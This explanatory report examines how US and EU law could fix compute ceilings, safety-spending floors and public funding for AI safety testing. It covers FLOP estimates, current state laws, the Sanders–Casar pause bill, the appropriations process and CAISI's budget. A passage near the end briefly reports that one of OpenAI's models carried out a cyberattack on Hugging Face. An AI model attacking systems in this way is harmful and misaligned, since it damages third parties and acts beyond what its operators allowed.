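# Binding compute and safety budgets for AI developers through legislation

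## What a compute budget and a safety budget are

A compute budget is the amount of computing work that a company puts into training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. A safety budget is the money, or the share of that computing work, that the company puts into making the models safe through work such as testing them for dangerous abilities, studying how they produce their answers, and finding ways to control them. Companies set both amounts themselves and can change them when they like.

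A legislature can take part of that decision away from companies. It can forbid them to use more than a given amount of compute, or require them to pay for safety work. It can also leave them alone and publicly fund research they do not do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic of these ideas in the US Congress, a bill to halt the training of the largest models until a new federal department had written safety rules.

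### Counting compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. To train the model, a computer feeds data through it, compares the output with what it should have been, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats these steps until the model is finished. This whole process is called a training run. For a language model, the data come in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word.

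Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. The two differ as distance differs from speed, but people often confuse them. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out FLOPs as operations "per second" where it means the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how to convert one into the other. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so it can perform up to about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

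Nobody needs to watch the chips to estimate the size of a training run. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb needs only two numbers:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, another 4. So for a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

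6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

At the A100's top speed, that is about 127,000 chip-weeks, or three months' work for 10,000 chips. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at top speed. The formula is also approximate. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula should count only the active parameters. It also covers only the main run, known as pre-training, and not the further training that turns the raw model into a product. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that this further training took around 1% as much compute as pre-training in most cases and 14% in the largest case they knew of. Developers have since done much more of it, so the omission now matters more.

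Frontier developers, the companies at the top of this scale, train the most capable general models. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one. According to an analysis on JD Supra, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than 10^26 operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It was the first American legislation to sort developers by compute, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the enacted text used the cost of compute, but the governor and legislative leaders agreed to replace this with a $500 million revenue test. A company can therefore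 be a frontier developer in one state and not in another. If the company in the worked example had trained no larger model, it would not count as a frontier developer in California.

### What "budget" can mean in law

In this field, "budget" can mean four different things. A compute ceiling is a legal maximum on the compute or hardware a developer may use. A safety floor is a legal minimum, in money or compute, that a developer must devote to safety work. Both bind private companies, and both need a regulatory statute and an office with the staff to enforce it. Public money for safety work binds the government instead, and in the United States it usually takes two laws, one to create the programme and one to fund it. Public compute is machine time that the government gives to researchers. It is treated separately from public money because a university group can have all its salaries paid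 and still lack the chips to study a large model.

An invented case shows how little the two private instruments overlap. Suppose a developer plans to use 10^27 FLOP in a year, a third of it in one enormous training run. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per run would outlaw the enormous run, leave the yearly total alone, and produce no safety research whatever. A floor of 10% would send 10^26 FLOP to safety experiments and leave every planned model legal. The floor, being a share, would also grow with the company, while the ceiling would stay where the legislature put it. (A levy is a cousin of the floor: the developer pays a public body or fund, which then decides how to spend the money.)

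### Ceilings and thresholds

Most of the compute numbers now in law are thresholds rather than ceilings or floors. A training run that exceeds a threshold is still lawful, but it triggers legal duties. Thresholds are easy to confuse with ceilings because the two can share the same figure, as they do in two current texts.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, uses 10^25 operations as well. Under the House version, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes it, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system of that size until the new Department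 of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made the required rules. The model of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would thus be legal in Europe, with a good deal of paperwork, and illegal in the United States for as long as the pause lasted. (The bill's permanent ban, on superintelligence, rests on what a system can do and not on its compute, so it is not a compute ceiling.)

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute the way Europe does. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, so regulators can use compute to identify the models that merit their attention. But they argue that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for danger. It should serve as a first filter, and the precautions a model needs should then be based on tests of that model. They would accept precautions based on compute alone only if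 regulators could lift those precautions once they proved unnecessary.

That reasoning counts against a ceiling more than the paper spells out. A threshold set too low puts a harmless model through some needless tests, but a ceiling set too low stops anyone from building the model and finding out that it was harmless. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when the department had its staff and rules, regardless of what anyone had learned about a particular model. Its defenders can answer that some mistakes allow no second attempt, and that a test after training comes too late for a model that was dangerous to train. Which error is worse depends on how likely one thinks such a model is, which FLOP calculations can't determine.

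A fixed compute ceiling goes out of date in two ways. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a ceiling set at the size of today's largest run would allow only a quarter of what developers wanted a year later. Engineers also learn to get more out of each operation. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points to sophisticated models that leading laboratories trained with less compute than their predecessors, and warns that FLOP thresholds may lose their relevance as a result. The same ceiling could therefore restrict companies more while doing less to limit risk. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the head of the new department would adjust the bill's figure every year.

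### When a budget binds

A budget binds a developer if and only if the law fixes it, somebody can measure it, and a breach has a consequence.

Fixing a budget in law matters because a company can revoke its own promises. Haykel recounts in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team within a year. When Casar introduced his bill, he said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

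Compute is easier to measure than safety spending. *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, from the legal research institute LawAI, says any threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and finds that compute meets this test best, though imperfectly. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Safety work has no comparable unit. Haykel, who writes for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists eight fields of research that should qualify for a tax incentive, including data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. Those three are respectable subjects, but a company could spend its entire safety budget on them without studying whether its model would help somebody build a weapon.

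The Sanders–Casar bill would punish reckless breaches of certain provisions with up to 20 years in prison. A requirement to spend public money raises a different problem, because the government is the party that has to comply and would breach the requirement by not spending.

### The argument for legislating

The main argument is that safety research is what economists call a positive externality, meaning that much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a project costs a developer $10 million, saves it $4 million in accidents and complaints, and saves everybody else $30 million. The developer should refuse the project because it would lose $6 million, even though the public should want it. Competition makes matters worse, because a company that moves staff and chips to safety gives its rivals time to catch up. A binding rule removes that disadvantage among the companies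 it covers.

Haykel argues along these lines that developers put far more capital into capability than into safety. He gives no figures for the gap, and his evidence is OpenAI's abandoned 20% pledge and reports that the company rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. Two episodes at one company are thin support for a claim about a whole industry, although the theory gives reason to expect the same elsewhere. The theory applies less to safety work that pays for itself because customers want it, such as stopping a model from leaking their data or inventing answers. The shortfall should be worst in work that protects people other than the developer and its customers, and a sensible spending floor would count little else.

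This argument does not establish that a floor is the right remedy. Haykel proposes a voluntary incentive, a 25% tax credit on qualifying research, whose value would depend heavily on how the law is drafted. In his example, a company spends $40 million and receives $10 million, which he treats as income exempt from tax. A true credit would reduce the company's tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income would save it about $2.1 million at the federal corporate rate of 21%. The argument also does not support a compute ceiling, because a ceiling funds no research. The case for a ceiling is based on the harm a model might do to others and the time a pause would provide. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced.

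### The doubts

A company can meet a safety spending floor without making its models safer. If it resents the requirement, it can relabel existing work, pay more for the same work, or choose research that will never delay a product. Haykel's proposal would make relabelling harder by requiring the company to spend more than it did the previous year and to publish its findings, but meeting those conditions would not show that any model had become safer. Deciding not to release a dangerous model, the most effective precaution, might not count as spending.

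The other large doubt is about rivals abroad. President Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States is winning and must keep winning. Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards such an agreement. Until there is one, this is a serious objection to a ceiling. At Heim and Koessler's growth rate, a year's pause leaves a developer with a quarter of the compute per run that it would otherwise have had.

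The same objection is much weaker against a modest floor. At the same growth rate, a developer that gives up 10% of its training compute reaches any given size of run about four weeks later than it otherwise would, and the delay does not grow from year to year. Export rules also affect the race. American rules already restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting their rental of restricted chips through data centres in other countries (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). How far a domestic limit would set American developers back relative to Chinese ones depends partly on how well such rules work. By May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

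### The law in December 2026

No law in force in the United States or the European Union at the start of December 2026 appears to cap a private AI developer's compute or fix the share of its resources that it must spend on safety. This is an inference from surveys of the field. CSIS compared nine frameworks up to June 2026, including the California and New York laws and the European code of practice, and found four duties common to them: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Developers have to spend money to meet these duties, but they decide how much. Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted federal law on 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Other countries may differ.

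Some measures come close to a compute budget. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But a company that cannot build in one county can build or rent in another. Two bills would let the government stop a developer in an emergency, though neither would fix an amount of compute in advance. The FRONTIER Act would give this emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, and its co-author Lori Trahan was still reworking it at the end of November. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, and was waiting in a House committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

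The Sanders–Casar bill, the only one of these with a compute ceiling, was also in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds in September, but Republicans controlled Congress then, and they lost both chambers in November. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The new majorities would be friendlier, but the president's executive order on AI rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

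## Authorising a programme and appropriating its money as two separate laws

In the United States, the law that creates a public programme is usually an authorisation, which gives the government the legal power to act but may provide no money. The money comes from an appropriation, which lets an agency commit funds and make payments from the Treasury for a stated purpose. Different committees write the two laws, usually at different times, and Congress can pass either without the other.

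An invented case makes the process easier to follow. Suppose Congress wants a federal office to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and wants it to have $100 million a year. (A real office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, already tests models.)

### From a bill to a payment

An authorising committee, which handles a subject such as science or commerce rather than spending, would write the bill that creates the office, puts it in a department and sets out its duties. The committee could add an authorisation of appropriations, a sentence stating that $100 million is "authorized to be appropriated" for the office in a given year, or "such sums as are necessary" if it preferred not to name a figure. This sentence is optional because a law that gives an agency duties is normally enough to support a later appropriation, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and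 the Appropriations Process*, written for Congress's research service.

The sentence authorising $100 million provides no money and can leave the office worse off. Under House and Senate rules it works as a ceiling on later appropriations, so giving the office $120 million would raise a procedural problem that wouldn't exist if the bill named no figure. An expiry date causes a similar problem. If the sentence covers only 2027 to 2031, the House will treat money for 2032 as unauthorised, even though the law that created the office never expires. According to Saturno, authorising committees write these sentences partly to influence the appropriators and partly to make agencies come back for review.

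*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the yearly timetable for appropriations. The president is supposed to send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February, and each agency then explains its own plans in detail. The Appropriations Committees of the House and Senate each have 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one bill a year. An office in the Commerce Department would fall under the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, which also funds the FBI and the census. Each subcommittee has a spending limit that the authorising law does not raise, so the $100 million would have to come from money that something else in the bill might have received.

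The subcommittee holds hearings and drafts its bill, and the full committee amends it and sends it to the floor. The House normally debates the bill under terms its Rules Committee sets. In the Senate, a simple majority can pass the bill, but ending debate on it may take 60 votes. Once the two chambers have agreed on a single text and the president has signed it, the office can start spending. The fiscal year begins on 1 October. Most of the money is available for that year only, though Congress can make it available for several years or until the agency has spent it.

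### When the annual bill is late

Congress seldom passes all its regular appropriations bills by 1 October. As of 2023, it had done so for only four fiscal years since 1977, most recently for 1997 (Saturno and Lynch, 2023). It passed none of them on time for fiscal 2026, which led to a 42-day lapse in funding, from 1 October to 11 November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). During a lapse, the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to spend, and those affected must close down most of their operations.

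To prevent a lapse in funding, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that usually keeps money flowing at the previous year's rate. The current one passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. President Trump signed it on 2 September 2026, and it expires on 11 December. By 30 November, none of the 12 regular appropriations bills for fiscal 2027 had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

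A continuing resolution keeps a programme at its old funding rate even when Congress has just decided to expand it. Suppose the testing office already existed and received $10 million in fiscal 2026, and Congress then authorised $100 million for 2027. For the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, the resolution would give the office about $2 million, in proportion to its 2026 funding.

A new office would get no money under the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the act forbids agencies to use the money to start any activity that had no funding in fiscal 2026, and GovConWire reports that the law Congress passed contains the same restriction. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists the restriction among the standard clauses.

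Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies. For the next continuing resolution, the White House has asked for $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project and a $2 billion increase for NASA's Artemis programme, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The AI office would need a sponsor who could get it a similar exception. The White House wants the resolution to run until 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expects one lasting until February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). An office that Congress created in the summer of 2026 could therefore have to wait until spring to hire anyone, even if nobody in Congress opposed it.

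### A rule that Congress can waive

Congress imposes this separation on itself. The Constitution requires only that money leave the Treasury "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", and it lets each chamber write its own rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed in *Federal Budget* (2025) that neither the Constitution nor any general statute requires a specific authorisation before an appropriation.

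The requirement comes from House Rule XXI and Senate Rule XVI. The House rule bars a general appropriations bill from containing spending "not previously authorized by law", with a narrow exception for public works already in progress. A member enforces the rule by raising a point of order, a formal objection that something breaks the chamber's rules. The bill's manager must then show that a law authorises the money. If the manager fails, the provision is removed and the House continues with the rest of the bill. If no member objects in time, the provision stays in the bill.

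Often no member gets the chance, because the House can waive the rule before debate begins, for the whole bill or for chosen parts. The rule also does not apply to continuing resolutions, which the House does not count as general appropriations bills. The Senate rule covers them, but it has broad exceptions and mainly restricts amendments that individual senators offer on the floor.

The amount of money involved shows how weak the barrier is. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) found 1,447 authorisations of appropriations that had expired before fiscal 2026 began. Congress had still provided $494 billion for 2026 in connection with 512 of them. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, criticises this practice in *Zombie programs and a 500 billion oversight failure*.

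The criticism has some force, since an expiry date does not lead to a review if nobody observes it. But the Congressional Budget Office's $494 billion total counts spending under lapsed funding guidance, which does not mean that agencies lacked the legal power to spend it. The law that gives an agency its duties often has no end date. GAO examined 17 of the largest agencies and found that each had a permanent authorisation.

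### Four outcomes for one office

The testing office does best if Congress both authorises and funds it, but even then the two amounts may differ. If Congress authorises $100 million and appropriates $40 million, the office gets $40 million.

If Congress authorises the office and appropriates nothing, the office exists in law but cannot pay anyone. Its department cannot fund it from another account unless a law permits the transfer. The office's legal duties still apply. Courts have held that the federal wildlife agency had to designate protected habitat for endangered species even when it lacked the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* (2016) recounts. A judge could likewise find the AI office in breach of a deadline that it had no staff to meet.

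Congress might instead skip the authorising bill and simply put $100 million for AI testing into the annual spending bill. A member could object, but if the provision became law, the money could be spent like any other appropriation. In the words of the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, such an appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization". The provision might not even break the rules, because the House accepts broad grants of power as authorisation and the Commerce Department has had a permanent one since 1903. But funding the office would not give it authority over anyone else, so it could test only the models that developers handed over willingly. Congress could use the spending bill to require developers to hand over their models, and that requirement would have full legal force, although the rules of both chambers discourage members from legislating in spending bills.

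If Congress passes neither law, there is no separate office, but a department may still do some testing. Congress usually appropriates a lump sum for each account, so a department could assign a few of its scientists to test AI models if its existing powers and the purpose of the account allowed it. The president could order the department to do so. However, an executive order provides no money, and the House does not accept one as an authorisation unless it is based on a statute.

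### The words around the money

Two or three words in a spending bill can determine whether Congress has reserved money for safety testing or merely allowed it to be spent. The House Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft fiscal 2027 bill for the Interior Department makes "up to $5,000,000" available for one set of purposes and "not to exceed $15,000" for official receptions. Both phrases set a maximum, so an agency that spends nothing on either item has complied. A line giving the testing office "up to $100 million" would likewise guarantee it nothing. Such limits are binding because the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to exceed a cap or break a condition that Congress has placed on their money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*.

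"Not less than" sets a binding minimum in an appropriation but not in an authorisation. The House has held that an authorisation of not less than a given amount is "simply an authorization", and Congress remains free to provide less or nothing. But if an appropriation act gives a department $500 million, "of which not less than $100 million shall be for testing AI models", the department may not use that $100 million for anything else. Such a provision is the nearest public equivalent of a safety floor, and it normally lasts for a year.

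The phrase "none of the funds may be used" is the strongest of these phrases. It can stop an agency from doing something that another law permits or even requires. Congress uses it on matters far larger than AI. In November 2026, four senators called for the next stopgap spending bill to bar the use of its money for offensive operations against Iran without congressional authorisation. One sentence in a spending bill could similarly defeat a compute ceiling without repealing it, by forbidding the enforcement office to use any of its funds to investigate breaches.

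Committees also write reports to accompany their bills, and these often contain the most detailed instructions. A report might direct a department to spend $20 million of its lump sum on AI testing. That instruction is law only if the act adopts it by reference, which Congress sometimes does. Agencies tend to comply even when it is not law, but only as long as they fear the committee, which will write their next budget.

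### Money outside the annual vote

Congress can avoid the yearly decision by writing the money into the authorising law. This is called mandatory spending, and it pays for most of the large benefit programmes. By 1998 it made up well over half of federal spending, according to a Congressional Budget Office text that the Senate Appropriations Committee reproduces in *Authorization vs Appropriation*. A law could likewise give the testing office $100 million this year and every year after, without the appropriators having to act each autumn.

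That would protect the office from neglect, but not from opponents. In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service a large sum to spend over many years. Republicans have since won significant cuts to that money in successive funding rounds, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026). Appropriators also dislike losing control. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 moves $69 billion into the regular annual budget from reconciliation, a separate kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) attributes the move to appropriators' concern about funding more defence work through reconciliation.

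Charging the industry does not necessarily free a programme from the appropriators either. The same Interior bill provides $42.7 million to administer mining claims and reduces that sum by the fees that claim holders pay. The fees cover much or all of the cost, but both the programme's funding and the permission to charge fees still go through the annual bill. An AI office that charged developers for testing could be funded the same way.

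### A ban needs no appropriation

Unlike a programme, a legal duty on a private company does not need an appropriation to take effect. If Congress forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the ban starts on the date in the statute. The Congressional Research Service confirms that prohibitions in an agency's founding statute stay in force whatever the agency's funding. However, the office that enforces the ban still needs funding.

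Suppose a 10^25-operation ceiling had been law during the funding lapse of autumn 2025, and the enforcement office had closed with the rest of the unfunded government. In 42 days, 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips running at top speed can perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so a developer could have started and finished an illegal run before the office reopened. Real runs are slower, but many developers now have more and better chips. Investigators could still have pursued the run afterwards as a crime or a civil offence, but the model would already have existed.

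Congress can make a ban less dependent on the office by letting others enforce it. The Endangered Species Act allows any citizen to sue over certain breaches, and these suits can proceed even when the responsible agency has no money for enforcement. This approach would work less well for a compute limit, because outsiders would struggle to find evidence of a training run inside a data centre, while neighbours can see a dead animal or a drained wetland.

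How a law is drafted also determines whether developers can train models when the office overseeing them has no money. They can if the law allows training unless the office objects, but not if it bans training until the office acts. The Sanders–Casar bill is of the second kind, because its pause would last until the new AI department had its staff and rules. Unless the department had another source of money, a later Congress that refused to fund it would prolong the pause. Opponents of the bill would then have to vote for the department's budget to get the chips running again, and the bill's strongest supporters would have a reason to vote against that budget.

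### Reasons for the separation, and its costs

The House originally separated spending from other legislation so that arguments about policy would not leave soldiers and clerks unpaid. In 1835, with the House worried about late spending bills, John Quincy Adams, by then a congressman, proposed limiting them to spending. Soon afterwards a bill to pay for fortifications failed because members had added other legislation to it, and in 1837 the House adopted the predecessor of today's rule.

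By that measure the separation has not succeeded, because Congress rarely finishes on time. It also has not kept policy out of spending bills, as the dispute over Iran shows. Members add policy because those bills have to pass, and no chamber rule removes that incentive. The delays might be worse without the rules, but that is hard to test.

A better defence is that the two decisions need different kinds of judgment. A committee that knows the subject can decide whether the government should test AI models and what powers the testers need. It is poorly placed to decide whether another million dollars would do more good there than at the FBI, because the appropriators, not the committee, have to find the money. They also revisit the question every year, which is useful in a young field. If the testing office turned out to duplicate what developers already did, the annual vote would give Congress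 an easy chance to cut it.

The drawback of separate laws is that either of two groups can stop a programme and neither has to answer for the result. An authorising committee can announce $100 million for AI safety knowing that the appropriators may never provide it, and the appropriators can say that they had to choose between programmes. Annual appropriations are adequate for a set of tests that takes three months, but they suit a research group badly if it needs several years of chips and staff who could earn far more at a developer. Congress can reduce this problem by making appropriations available for several years, while still passing the two laws separately.

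### The next Congress

None of these devices can guarantee money permanently because "one Congress cannot bind a future Congress", as the Comptroller General wrote in 1956. Each new Congress has the same power to make law as the last, and if two statutes cannot be reconciled, the later one prevails. Even laws that require Congress to authorise spending before appropriating money have no practical effect when Congress ignores them. One such law covers much of the defence budget, and GAO considers an appropriation made in breach of it valid. The Senate committee's text of the current continuing resolution sets aside four similar requirements for foreign affairs and intelligence.

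A later appropriations act can override a funding minimum that Congress set in an earlier law. A 1970 law set minimum totals for airport grants, but later appropriations acts limited the grants to less. Los Angeles sued for the original amount. In *City of Los Angeles v. Adams* (1977), a federal appeals court ruled against the city and followed what it called "Congress's last word on the matter". Later appropriations acts could likewise override a law promising AI safety researchers at least $100 million a year for ten years.

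Courts protect a person who already has an unconditional right to be paid. John Langston represented the United States in Haiti under a law that entitled him to $7,500 a year. Congress later appropriated only $5,000, and the Supreme Court held in 1886 that he could recover the rest, because the appropriation acts had not changed the law that fixed his salary. Drafters who want to avoid such claims make a payment "subject to the availability of appropriations", and courts have enforced that condition.

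A Congress that wants its work to outlast it can therefore do so more easily with a rule than with a programme. A compute ceiling without an end date stays in force until both chambers and the president agree to repeal it, or Congress overrides a veto. An annual appropriation runs out unless they agree to renew it. From January 2027 the new Democratic majorities will be able to block a spending bill on their own, but they will usually need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature to pass one.

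## Public money for AI safety testing and research

Congress allows up to $10 million a year for CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models. The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration kept it but dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. No statute establishes CAISI, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to pass one. He told a hearing in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency.

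### Ten million dollars at most

President Trump signed the act that funded CAISI for fiscal 2026 on 23 January 2026, almost four months into that fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). In a joint explanatory statement, the appropriations committees directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million could go to CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

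Congress guaranteed minimum funding for NIST's AI work overall, but not for the part that tests frontier models. Explanatory statements often lack legal force, but Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress directed every agency covered by this bill to follow the statement.

CAISI had received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that the compute in the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year. If that rate continued, those runs became 16 times larger over two years while the budget for testing the resulting models stayed the same.

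### The figures for 2027

President Trump has asked for $27 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, which is slightly above the 2026 cap, perhaps because it includes an adjustment for inflation. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The $16 million is the only programme increase in the request, which would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

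The House Appropriations Committee offers less. It sent its bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the full House on 15 May 2026. Its report on the bill (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) provides "up to" $15 million for CAISI, but NIST must use some of that for a new grant programme on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. The committee names no amount for these grants. If they took $5 million, CAISI would have no more for testing than it has now. By contrast, the committee gives quantum research "not less than" its 2026 funding.

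The account that would fund CAISI is also shrinking. House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate that, excluding community projects, the bill provides $725 million for NIST's research, $119 million less than in 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own bills on 12 November. The one that covers NIST is still a draft for the committee to amend. It gives NIST $1.1 billion, against the House committee's $1.3 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which doesn't single out CAISI. The draft itself, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), reserves at least $16.4 million for enforcing duties on unfairly priced Chinese imports, more than the House committee's maximum for CAISI.

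### The bills to make CAISI permanent

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure, but wanted one that would not endanger the bill's progress.

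As written, the bill could weaken CAISI's position, though it is meant to strengthen it. The bill's $20 million would act as a ceiling on later appropriations, so the president's request for $27 million could face a procedural objection.

Three weeks earlier, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a discussion draft of a larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also block some state AI laws and have CAISI oversee new federal duties for the largest developers, so the office would have much more to do with its $100 million a year. Those developers would have to hire independent auditors themselves, so part of the cost of checking them would not appear in the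 federal budget.

*S. 3952* (Young, Cantwell and colleagues, 2026), a separate Senate bill on AI standards, went to the commerce committee in February. If these bills lapse in January, H.R. 9363 should be easier to revive than most because the science committee voted for it unanimously.

### How much would be enough

When Obernolte withdrew his amendment, he conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". A month later, he told a hearing that the amount would be closer to $100 million a year. The day before that hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte cited the attack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

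The attack is a good reason to want more testing, but it doesn't show what testing costs. NIST's $27 million is more useful for that because there is a published list of what the increase would buy. The increase would create 34 posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expects to fill them gradually, so it plans for 25 full-time staff in the first year, who would cost about $5.1 million in pay and benefits. The other $11 million of the increase would go mostly to contracts, equipment, communications and utilities.

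Recruitment is the hardest part. The senior scientists on NIST's list would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants an organisation that attracts them for "tours of duty", a few years of public service before returning to better-paid work, and he agreed that this takes resources. CAISI may also need rules that let it pay more, because a larger budget creates more posts but doesn't make them more attractive.

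H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, admitted that nobody yet knew the right number, and withdrew that amendment too. If Congress raised the budget to $100 million and kept the cap, CAISI would have to spend much of the extra money on contractors, computers and other staff. Those are useful, but CAISI would still need experts to design the tests and judge the results.

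NIST may not be able to absorb a sudden tenfold increase in funding. According to its accounts, by the end of fiscal 2025 it had committed only $38 million of the $51 million Congress gave it for AI work that year. It had 81 AI posts, with the equivalent of 67 people working in them. These figures are weak evidence about CAISI alone, because they cover all of NIST's AI work in a year when the government changed hands. Still, they suggest that a gradual increase over several years would be better spent than $100 million arriving at once.

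The appropriate sum also depends on what Congress wants CAISI to do. In January Kratsios urged CAISI to concentrate on standards, which NIST has long written. Testing costs more because every new model needs fresh work. With the increase, NIST promises to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from 2029 instead of five. The extra $16 million works out to $4 million for each additional report in 2027, although it would also pay for research and for tests that CAISI never publishes.

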